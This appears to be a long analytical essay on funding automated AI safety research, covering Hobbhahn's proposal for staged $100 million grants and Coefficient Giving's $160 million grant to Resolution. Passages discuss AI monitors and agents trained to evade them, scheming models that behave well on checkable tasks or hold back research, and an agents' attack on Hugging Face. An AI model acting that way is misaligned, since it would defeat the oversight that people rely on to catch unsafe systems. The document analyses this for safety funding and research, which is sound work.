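The Alignment Project usually gave its grantees no more than £1 million each. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, which Marius Hobbhahn posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 April 2026, proposed grants about eighty times that size, with nearly all of the money spent on compute. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming and develops ways to monitor AI agents. He wants funders to pay for pipelines, meaning repeatable processes in which agents do most of the work and which anyone can scale up by buying more compute.

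He thinks very advanced AI may be close, so funders should spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. He wants them to pay better salaries and let organisations grow faster, but he doesn't think this could use up so much money quickly enough, whereas he thinks AI labour could. In an earlier post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he anticipated a period when developers could run thousands of copies of a system about as productive as a top researcher. The grants are meant to have working pipelines ready by then.

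### Three grants and their tests

Hobbhahn offers the following amounts as an example.

| Grant | Total | For the pipeline | Share | For staff and overheads | What the group must show first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | $3 million | 60% | $2 million | A plausible sketch of a pipeline, ideally with some evidence that it can scale |
| Second | $14 million | $10 million | 71% | $4 million | A plot in which some measure of safety rises with spending |
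| Third | $108 million | $100 million | 93% | $8 million | The same plot, extended to higher spending with little or no sign of diminishing returns |

Spending on the pipeline rises 33-fold between the first grant and the third, while spending on everything else rises fourfold. A group that received all three grants would get $127 million, about three and a half times the Alignment Project's total of £27 million.

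Before the first grant, the funder and the group agree on a "scaling condition", the evidence that would justify the second grant. By default this is the plot of a proxy for safety against money spent. Hobbhahn's example of a proxy is the number of distinct, badly misaligned "features" (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) that interpretability tools find inside a model, provided that a human expert agrees that they are bad, varied and of high quality. With the second grant, the group might add four points to the plot. Before the third, it also has to show that gains on the proxy still mean more safety. The first grant would last a year, but the third could follow the second within a few months.

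The last test is weaker than it looks, because the plot would stop at around $10 million and the funder would then pay for ten times as much. Suppose a model has 1,000 distinct faults, the easiest ones turn up first, and a pipeline that has spent *s* million dollars has found 1,000 × *s* / (*s* + 50) of them. It finds about 57 faults for $3 million and 167 for $10 million. The average yield per million dollars falls by only 12%, from 19 faults to 17, so a hopeful funder could easily conclude that returns were barely diminishing. At $100 million, the pipeline would have found 667 faults, or 7 per million dollars. That might still be worth paying for, but it is far fewer than the 1,670 faults predicted by extending a straight line from the $10 million result.

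A group that passes every test has to publish enough for others to reproduce the pipeline. It could then help AI companies adopt its methods, join one of those companies, become a business, or ask for $1 billion. Companies could apply from the start, for a grant restricted to the project.

Some funders told Hobbhahn that they should first understand the possible research areas better. He replied that a public offer would get more people to work out the details. He also thinks it would attract entrepreneurs, who have other good options and would not otherwise imagine that a safety funder might pay for something this big.

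### Where the compute would go

Hobbhahn considers monitoring and control the most ready areas. A monitor reads the record of what an agent did and flags misbehaviour. Researchers can train one on real records with artificial failures added, or on failures staged in realistic environments, and he thinks they could produce millions of good examples. They can also have one group of agents try to evade the monitor while another improves it. Almost every part of the problem has a score that agents can try to raise. Hobbhahn discloses a commercial interest in the area, since Apollo is building a product around this research.

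Automated auditing is another candidate. Hobbhahn wants a much better version of Petri, the tool Anthropic used to check its agents' results, because he finds Petri's scenarios unrealistic and too similar to one another. A related kind of auditing agent would also look inside the model for misaligned concepts. Both would need safeguards against developers training their models on the audit scenarios, since passing the audit would mean little after such training.

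He expects evaluations of what models tend to do to be harder to scale, since somebody has to judge whether a scenario is realistic and whether it measures the right thing. His best guess is a large grid that pairs realistic situations with feared failures, with agents turning each pair into a test. A thousand situations and a hundred failures would make 100,000 tests. Such a grid could clearly use a great deal of compute, but it is much less clear who would check that the tests are valid.

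Automated conceptual research is "in some sense, the holy grail", but current models do it worst. It includes working out what scheming is and what evidence would rule it out. Hobbhahn finds that models produce poor ideas in the fields he knows well, and that they seem to give some answer instead of searching for a good one. He expects reinforcement learning to help, but good training tasks are hard to find because graders must first understand the concepts. Groups could build data sets for such training, or collect what alignment researchers know in a form that models can use. He expects many of these grants to fail early and thinks more people should try anyway.

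So the compute would go first to the areas with the clearest scores, and the area he values most might not receive more than the first $5 million.

### Objections to the grants

The most common worry about the plan is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it. Agents might raise the score without making any model safer. Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen and would look for sturdier measures. If every measure in a programme failed, he would treat that as useful evidence and end the programme. The staged design makes an early failure fairly cheap. If ten groups got the first grant, three got the second and one got the third, the funder would spend $50 million, $42 million and $108 million respectively, so more than half the money would go to the group that had passed both tests.

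But this works only if somebody notices that the measure has become unreliable. Held-out benchmarks like those in Anthropic's August study catch a method that has only learned the quirks of particular tests, but not a mistake that all the tests share. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when agents invent the measures as well as optimise them, because all later work that relies on a flawed measure inherits the flaw. Hobbhahn leaves the decision to the funder and the group, and after two successful grants both would have reasons to want the third.

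A commenter on Hobbhahn's post doubted the example measure because a well-behaved model also has to recognise terrible behaviour, so it presumably has features for it too. Finding them would be weak evidence of misalignment. The commenter also argued that $100 million is a substantial part of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a top score ought to mean that a substantial part of the risk has gone. That standard becomes less demanding as the field's budget grows. A $108 million grant would be 11% of annual spending of $1 billion, but only 0.2% of $50 billion.

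Spillover into capabilities is mainly a problem for conceptual research. A model that gets better at vague questions in alignment will probably get better at vague questions in general, including how to build stronger models. Hobbhahn says he doesn't know how much the work would favour safety, but argues that somebody will have to do it anyway, since most leading AI companies plan to use automated research to align their most powerful systems. He also expects some gains to be specific to safety, just as training in cybersecurity still helps a model that is already a good programmer. Grantees should be careful about what they publish and be willing to close the project if it helps capabilities more than safety.

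If the companies will do this research regardless, as the first reply argues, a grant does less additional harm but also less additional good. Caution about publication also conflicts with Hobbhahn's own rule that grantees must publish their pipelines for the public benefit. A funder would have to decide before signing whether caution or publication matters more, and should probably choose caution for conceptual research.

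Another commenter on the post objects that a central funder with separate grantees would leave each organisation trying to improve its own safety score alone, and that small groups such as METR or Apollo might get further by working openly with universities, companies and independent researchers. *Automating AI Safety Research Requires an Open Ecosystem, Not Bigger Grants*, an earlier piece by the same commenter, makes this case at length. Hobbhahn's publication rule partly answers the objection, but it applies at the end, after a group may have spent $113 million on compute. Publishing the measure and the failed attempts after each grant would cost very little and would let outsiders look for flaws before the largest payment. Groups would still need the money, however, if the experiments really require that much compute.

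A third reader asked what an independent group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could not, given that the companies have the best models, plenty of compute and experienced staff. An independent group may have nothing extra to offer for research on unreleased models. For monitoring and auditing, though, it can work across several companies' models, and its results become public. It also has less to lose by reporting that a model is dangerous.

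### Whether funders could hand out the money

Commenters also disagree about what large grants would displace. One says that funders have money to spare and could add these grants without taking anything from existing organisations. In reply, another agrees about the money, at least for "CG" (presumably Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder), but says that CG has too few staff to allocate it, so time spent on automation grants would be taken from other applications.

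Qualified grantmakers are hard to hire. According to a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Julian Hazell, who wrote an earlier version of the post, thought new grantmakers needed perhaps six or more years of work experience and a focus on AI safety. Very large grants partly ease this shortage because one decision can allocate $108 million. But Hobbhahn wants quick decisions based on technical evidence, and a grantmaker who misreads a graph could waste more than the Alignment Project's entire budget on one grant.

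*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* goes further and argues that a thousand times as many grantmakers would not help, because the field lacks the talent and ideas to use a large influx of money. It adds that automated research might one day supply what is missing, and might then need all the funding to run its experiments. Hobbhahn is betting that this will happen soon enough to prepare for. Whether he is right depends on how much of the work agents can do without a person checking it.

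### How much checking the work needs

The staff budget gives a rough idea of how much agent work there would be for each person. If an hour of staff time costs $100 with overheads and an agent-hour costs $22, the price of tokens and training in Anthropic's April experiment, the first grant would buy about 7 agent-hours for every staff-hour, the second 11 and the third 57.

Whether 57 is too many depends on the type of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three types by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, and mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. His examples are philosophy and futurism, and he thinks humans have a much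 weaker record of reaching agreement in such fields.

Hobbhahn's monitoring projects are mostly number-go-up work, so a program could do most of the scoring, and 57 hours of agent work for each hour of expert time might be fine. Auditing is closer to normal science, and an expert has to look at the faults the agents find, or perhaps only a sample of them. In conceptual research, the expert would have one hour to judge 57 hours of an agent's reasoning, with no experiment to show whether it was right.

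AI assistance could let experts evaluate more research per hour. It could help people evaluate the output, for example by having a second system criticise it. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far this can go, and doubts that it would let ordinary crowd workers judge new research in string theory. People could also evaluate the process that produced the output, by studying how a model behaves on tasks they can check and using that to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks this could work very well if the model isn't scheming. A scheming model could deliberately behave well on the checkable tasks, or hold back good research it could do.

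Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because most of the work that would improve these methods is itself empirical. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, on how training generalises and on detecting scheming, and the results would help people trust agents with conceptual questions later. On this view, Hobbhahn's order of spending makes sense, because money spent on monitoring and auditing now pays for some of the tools that conceptual research will need. Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies face similar evaluation problems elsewhere and will pay to solve them, although the solutions may come too late.

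A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was less reassured. The reader argued that capabilities research can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and that developers can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment research relies on human judgement that may be faulty, and one failure could be permanent. It might therefore be harder to automate, and beyond some point more effort might not close the gap. If so, large grants would still speed up alignment research, but it would keep falling behind capabilities research.

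### When more research makes the answer worse

Bowkis and colleagues doubt even the apparently easy cases, because tasks that look well defined require many judgement calls. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret ambiguous responses. It can also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model under test could read it.

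For a funder, the most serious worry Bowkis and colleagues raise is about combining results to judge whether a new model is scheming. They imagine ten papers that each suggest it is not. The risk looks very low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher than it looks if they all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that scheming seems 50% likely at first, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers shift the odds by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the estimated probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. If the ten papers all repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds shift only by a factor of 2, and the probability is 33%. Paying for a hundred such papers would leave the probability at 33% and add no safety, but anyone who treated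 them as independent would conclude that scheming is practically impossible.

Real papers would fall between these extremes. Human researchers also share assumptions, but agents share more, and they write faster than reviewers can read. People could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter, but then they would be trusting its judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for this kind of judgement, and neither is ready. Developers could train them on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. But nobody can measure whether it does without a way to grade the harder tasks. Developers could instead break a hard question into parts that people can check, but some parts will still call for judgement, and existing methods don't combine correlated answers well.

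The argument is strongest against using agents to certify that a powerful model is safe. It is weaker against a grant for better monitors, because a monitor that catches more misbehaviour is useful even if nobody can calculate the total risk. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Their forecast that errors will become harder to spot is plausible, but they support it mainly with reasoning and examples from the history of science. Chen and colleagues, whose agents did so well on measurable faults, cite the Bowkis paper when warning that their own results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They add that benchmarks need updating as models improve and the old tasks become easier, so a funder would have to keep paying people to rebuild them.

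### Judgement as the bottleneck

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws a practical conclusion for funders. Writing in March, he divides research into four categories:

- Specified execution, such as running a known test on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test or finding a proof strategy.
- Formalisation, which turns a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining deceptive alignment well enough to be confident that a test for it tests the right thing.
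- Strategic judgement about which research is worth doing.

He expected that within 6 to 12 months AI would carry out nearly all alignment-relevant tasks that someone had already specified. In formalisation, he expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive by suggesting ideas for them to judge, with no sudden leap within 18 months. He therefore argued that funders should stop paying for people whose main job is to carry out experiments that somebody else has specified. He wanted the money to go to open-ended work, formalisation, research tools and senior researchers with good taste in problems, though he had low confidence in the hiring advice.

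Suppose execution takes 60% of the time in a research project and judgement takes 40%. If agents make execution ten times faster, the project takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so research speeds up about 2.2 times. Even if execution became instantaneous, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. Doubling the speed of judgement as well would raise that limit to 5 times. Past a certain point, spending more of a $100 million grant on agents adds almost nothing unless they also help with judgement.

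Anthropic starts from the same shortage but is more optimistic. Handing well-specified problems to agents gives researchers more time for the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. This is a good reason to buy agents, but the benefit is limited. The researcher in the example above gains at most 60% of her week, and another million dollars of compute can't free the same hours again. This calculation does not apply where brute force can replace judgement, for instance when agents try thousands of mediocre ideas and the good ones can be identified with a reliable score. Hobbhahn wants to start with projects of this kind.

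Events since March support parts of Africa's forecast. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas behind the safety work on its recent models. But execution has been slower to automate than he expected, at least by OpenAI's count. In autumn 2026, agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. His 12-month forecast runs until March 2027, but a funder who stopped paying for implementation in spring 2026 would have stopped too early.

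He was too cautious about mathematics. He expected theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experiments in machine learning, and noted that the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Those problems are already formalised and have computer-checkable answers, so the result doesn't bear on his claim about formalisation. For that claim he relies on interviews and his own team's experience, in which three of five agendas still lacked precise questions, and he calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!"

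Africa is also not a fully independent source. Bowkis and colleagues thank him for reviewing their paper, and both he and they draw on Carlsmith.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has tried automation at a small scale. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system the team built to speed up its own research did not prove valuable for that purpose, but was useful for collecting examples of how automated research goes wrong. The team has been studying the logs of its runs, and in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* it sets out to learn how failures depend on the choice of task, the metric and the instructions from people. The team's experience is a reason to fund the first stage before promising money for the third, though one small team's disappointing result doesn't show that a $5 million project would fail.

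*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that useful automation of alignment research depends on institutional capacity, which smarter models don't supply. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. That assumption has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, the $2 million for staff in Hobbhahn's first grant may matter more than the $3 million for compute, and funders should make many such grants early instead of saving their money for the critical period.

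Limits on judgement and institutions together make $100 million of compute hard to absorb well in 2026, except perhaps in monitoring and some kinds of auditing. Funders could test this more cheaply by plotting a different measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses its own agents to look for them. A group could report what share of the hidden errors it catches as the collection grows from ten papers to a thousand. Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make by accident, so a good score would not settle the question, but a falling score would be a strong reason not to make the third grant.

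## Resolution: a $160 million grant for partly automated alignment theory

In July 2026 the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that had launched a month earlier. Resolution develops mathematical theories of alignment, tests them in experiments, and wants AI systems to do much of the work. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

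The founders came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. The organisation was first called Sequent. Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders changed the name after two weeks because a friend's startup was already using it.

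### What Resolution studies

AI companies mostly judge their alignment methods by testing the resulting models. Resolution's founders doubt that such tests can show how a far more capable system will behave in situations its developers don't control. They want principled reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system.

A better theory of how neural networks learn might supply some of these reasons, by ruling out certain kinds of misalignment on the basis of the training data and method alone. Others could come from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it runs for long enough on enough data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to find one for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under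 simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. An asymptotic guarantee does not specify how much data is enough, so a company would still have to work that out before training a model.

The founders don't expect any one approach to be highly likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving listed six areas to start with:

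- Learning theory, which studies how training shapes what a network learns.
- Scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems.
- Complexity theory, which can describe how a reasoner with little computing power might check one with much more.
- Personas, or bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a model. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to praise dictators.
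- Agent foundations, which includes the study of systems that reason about themselves.
- Philosophy, including what it means for a model to be honest.

The areas are meant to fill each other's gaps. Learning theory might identify the "knobs" that control a model's behaviour during training, while scalable oversight helps decide how to set them. This is one of the founders' reasons for building a single large organisation. If superintelligence arrived in two to three years, as Irving thinks most likely, separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only four to six times. A large organisation can also share the cost of automation and of the security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to their best models.

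### Proofs as a filter

Resolution also chose theory because a computer can check a proof, which may make theory easier to automate. As Irving describes it, people choose the definitions and decide how to model a problem. Agents then propose conjectures, try to prove them, search for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

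Combining proofs with experiments should also catch more errors than either would alone. Suppose agents come up with 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. If experiments pass 90% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones, 9 right and 198 wrong ideas remain. If attempts at a proof then pass 90% of the remaining right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones, about 8 right and 10 wrong remain. An expert can review 18 ideas much more carefully than 207. But this invented example assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if both rely on the same false assumption about training.

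The founders acknowledge that their theories will be toy versions of the real problem, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt, which experiments could reduce. They also suspect that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics, and say models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

One of Irving's examples shows why theory needs experiments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate a physics problem before a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could win by giving a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that the argument seemed muddled, and the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. The same problem could affect any method in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Irving says the problem is easy to describe mathematically,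 but researchers discovered it by watching people argue, and they still have no good solution.

Resolution's founders are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems aren't scheming, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues for the reasons. They expect to begin with something like ordinary agentic coding, in which people and models take turns building a large piece of work. Much of the early effort will go into prompts, tests and tools that let a model check its work against a model from another family.

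### The terms of the grant

The grant has a base of $108 million. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. According to Resolution, the base includes a small budget for regranting to other researchers and shared infrastructure. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far.

Of the $160 million, $108 million is committed, and the other $52 million is closer to a conditional pledge. Resolution didn't state in its announcement how much it had already received. The $108 million alone falls within the $100–150 million the founders set out to raise, and they plan to seek at least ten times as much if the early work succeeds.

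The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution announced it in the week of 10 July, so the two sides must have started talking by about the end of May, before the public launch. The Alignment Project, which held an open competition, took over six months from its launch to announce awards.

The base happens to equal the largest grant in Hobbhahn's proposal, but he would pay that much only after two smaller grants had produced results. Resolution received its commitment before it had any results as an organisation, and the announced conditions for the remaining $52 million concern its ability to use the money rather than what the money achieves. That may be reasonable for theory, where progress is hard to quantify, but it means Coefficient Giving is relying mainly on its judgement of the founders and their plan.

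### Salaries and compute

Resolution's announcement doesn't say how long the grant will last or how it will be split between salaries and compute. It says only that the compute will include tokens and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs. Other figures allow a rough estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution was approaching 30 staff and had merged with Timaeus. The founders aim for 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years of the launch. Hiring may go faster than that, since an AI-generated summary of an operations vacancy on an effective altruism website's *Opportunities Board* mentions growth to more than 60 staff in six months.

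Resolution pays high salaries for a nonprofit. Its job advert *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists five salary levels in Berkeley, from $236,000 to $930,000. Someone who can run a well-defined project usually starts at $236,000 or $346,000. The *Research Engineer* advert offers remote staff between $141,000 and $738,000.

The table below compares a smaller organisation with a larger one. The smaller one grows evenly from 30 to 40 people over two years, pays an average salary of $300,000 and receives only the base grant. The larger one grows from 30 to 80, pays an average of $480,000 and receives the full $160 million. Neither grows after that. In both cases, benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter to salaries, 10% of the grant goes to offices, security and regrants, and the rest buys compute.

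The grant lasts either two or three years. Two years matches the staffing target. It also matches the length of an earlier Coefficient Giving grant to another theory group, the Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*.

| Final size | Grant | Period | Staff | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | $108 million | 2 years | $26 million | $71 million | 66% |
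| 40 people | $108 million | 3 years | $41 million | $56 million | 52% |
| 80 people | $160 million | 2 years | $66 million | $78 million | 49% |
| 80 people | $160 million | 3 years | $114 million | $30 million | 19% |

On these assumptions, staff would take between 24% and 71% of the money and compute between 19% and 66%. The last row is the least plausible, because the founders expect most of their impact to come from automation that uses "lots of tokens". If compute ran short, they would probably hire fewer people or raise more money. Hiring faster, to reach 60 people within six months and 80 after two years, would add about $10 million to the staff costs in the third row.

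Resolution would have far fewer agents per person than Hobbhahn's largest grant would pay for. If an agent-hour costs $22, as in Anthropic's April experiment, and staff work 1,800 hours a year, the compute in the table would provide 4 to 26 agent-hours per hour of staff time. Hobbhahn's grant would provide 57, but a lower ratio suits theoretical work.

Irving also thinks spending on tokens and chips within any one area has strongly diminishing returns. Even if one area did very well, he would keep funding the others, because the first few million dollars in each should buy more than the last few million in the most successful one. Hobbhahn's largest grant would instead go to a single pipeline.

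### How much of the grant is for automation

If only projects run by agents count as automated alignment research, the figure could be as low as $7.5 million, or about 5% of the full grant. This estimate uses the smallest compute budget in the table, $30 million, and assumes that half of it is spent on tokens and half on chips. It also assumes that agents running their own projects use half of the tokens and ordinary coding help uses the rest. It excludes salaries.

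If any use of AI as a research tool counts as automated alignment research, the figure could be as high as $144 million, or 90% of the grant. Nearly everyone at Resolution will presumably use AI models, so this figure includes all staff and compute costs and excludes only the 10% for offices, security and regrants.

An estimate of around $50 million is more informative than either extreme. In the third row of the table, half of the compute would buy $39 million of tokens. Spending a fifth of the staff budget on people who build the automation or check its output would add $13 million, for a total of $52 million, or about a third of the grant. Resolution is hiring for this work, since research automation is one of its two tracks for research engineers. The share will probably start lower, while people and models still take turns, and rise if agents become able to do more on their own.

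Some of the grant will also pay for research on trustworthiness. The philosophy team plans to study which kinds of conceptual work researchers can safely delegate to models, and whether they should delegate any. Work on scalable oversight would count too. If that area received a sixth of the $144 million, it would get $24 million, though Irving says the areas needn't be the same size. This money can't simply be added to the estimate for automation, because agents may do some of the oversight research.

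Even the low estimate is much larger than the costs Anthropic has reported for particular experiments, and would pay for the ten searches in its August study more than 600 times over. But most of Resolution's money may well go to people doing alignment theory, who could continue without the agents if automation proved disappointing.

### Comparison with other grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety for about a decade, but its earlier grants for technical work were much smaller. In 2022, it gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years. According to Longterm Wiki, its 2025 call for technical safety proposals was for $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million per area. If Resolution divided its base funding equally among its six areas, each would get $18 million.

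In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI later asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies deception and the robustness of AI systems, received a similar sum that year from several funders, including Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to expand the nonprofit's research team from 15 people to more than 30. The money also has to cover a new governance team, fellowships for at least 20 people a year and more workshops, so only part of it is for technical research.

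| Recipient | Year | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | $1.25 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Technical safety call, 21 areas | 2025 | $40 million | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30 million | Several, including Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | 2025 | $36 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Alignment Project | 2026 | £27 million (about $36 million) | Governments, companies and philanthropists |
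| Resolution | 2026 | $108–160 million | Coefficient Giving |

The base alone is three times the Redwood grant. But these amounts cover different periods and purposes. Adding them could also count some of Coefficient Giving's money twice, since a recipient of funding from the 2025 call could also be listed separately.

The grant partly addresses a criticism recorded by Longterm Wiki, that Coefficient Giving's recent technical funding favoured evaluations over alignment research. It also strengthens another criticism listed there, that too much of the field depends on one funder. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, including global health and animal welfare. Even if Coefficient Giving counted all $160 million in 2026, the grant would be 8% of that total.

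Coefficient Giving wants more projects this ambitious. Its *Project Tailwind* call, open in September 2026, invites founders to take on critical AI safety problems "that no one owns".

### Where the researchers come from

Resolution's founders write that new funding is already hard to use because too few experienced researchers are available to join founding teams, and that they may worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which could reduce opportunities for young researchers. The founders say this would be unwelcome because new ideas become more valuable when agents can test them quickly.

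The damage depends on where the recruits would otherwise have worked. Irving hopes to attract strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment, and each of them would make the field bigger. He also thinks many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many. If he is right, hiring from the companies would help the field without making it bigger.

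Hiring from governments and small nonprofits is harder to defend, and Resolution's first staff came from both. Irving says that AISI finds talented junior people much easier to hire than senior researchers, so it may struggle to replace the senior researchers it lost. Irving himself left because his family wanted to return to the United States. Timaeus no longer exists as a separate group. Resolution has therefore added fewer people to alignment research than it employs.

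Salaries could widen the effect, because Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. A small group that loses its only senior theorist to a $451,000 salary may have to close a line of research. The founders hope to compensate smaller organisations by publishing openly, sharing their automation tools where security allows and encouraging funders to support those organisations. The regranting budget could also help, though it is small.

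### Expected money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much more money may soon be available. In its grant announcement, Resolution anticipates an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic shareholders once the company goes public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that public listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of such assets each year would mean roughly $40 billion in annual giving. If 1% of that went to alignment research, the field would receive about $400 million a year, two and a half times the full Resolution grant.

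These are projections rather than pledges, and nobody has assigned 1% or any other share to alignment. Stan (2026) emphasised in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the money depends on two stock market listings. The Anthropic money also depends on many individual shareholders, and Berger says Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much of their giving it will handle.

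The OpenAI Foundation has made firmer promises. It controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. That month it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with no deadline, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion within about a year.

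Alignment researchers will get only some of this money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that health will be a major focus, and that the resilience programme covers young users' safety and preparation for biological threats as well as model safety. The foundation has only a short record in this area. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning superintelligence.

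Other donors are ready to give now. Coefficient Giving's job advert, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. His fortune and their foundation together still held about $21 billion in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

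New money from the AI companies' owners could compromise Resolution's independence. Its founders chose not to join a lab partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is too hard to solve in time. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomes an organisation independent enough to raise the alarm about dangerous work at the labs. But a warning that led governments to halt AI development would reduce the wealth of donors who hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

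Coefficient Giving's main donors have faced a milder version of this conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 his and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large profit to philanthropy and avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This protects against personal gain, but the vehicle still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Resolution hopes to draw its next round of funding from a mixture of sources, which would make it less dependent on any one donor but would do little to reduce the conflict if most of those sources hold shares in the same two companies.

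## Is automated alignment research neglected?

Funders who expect billions of dollars in new donations will have to decide which research to fund. Some, including Coefficient Giving, draw on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and looks for problems that are both important and neglected. Automated alignment research seems neglected, since hardly anyone works on it by name. But AI companies are already spending heavily to automate research in general, so it isn't obvious how much a funder would add.

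### The formula

The standard way to compare problems is to multiply three factors. Coefficient Giving created the first version, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor a quantitative definition:

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
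| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ added person or dollar |

When the factors are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per added person or dollar.

The formula favours neglected problems because it assumes diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. If total progress is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the resources spent so far and *k* reflects how tractable the problem is, one more unit adds about *k* / *R*. An extra person in a field of ten then does ten times as much as in an equally tractable field of a hundred. *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)* offers some evidence from mathematics. Mathematicians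 prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

Arb Research's headcounts give a worked example. It estimates that weak-to-strong generalization has 2–20 FTEs and reverse engineering has 100–200.

| Agenda | FTEs now | Increase from one more FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization, low estimate | 2 | 50% |
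| Weak-to-strong generalization, high estimate | 20 | 5% |
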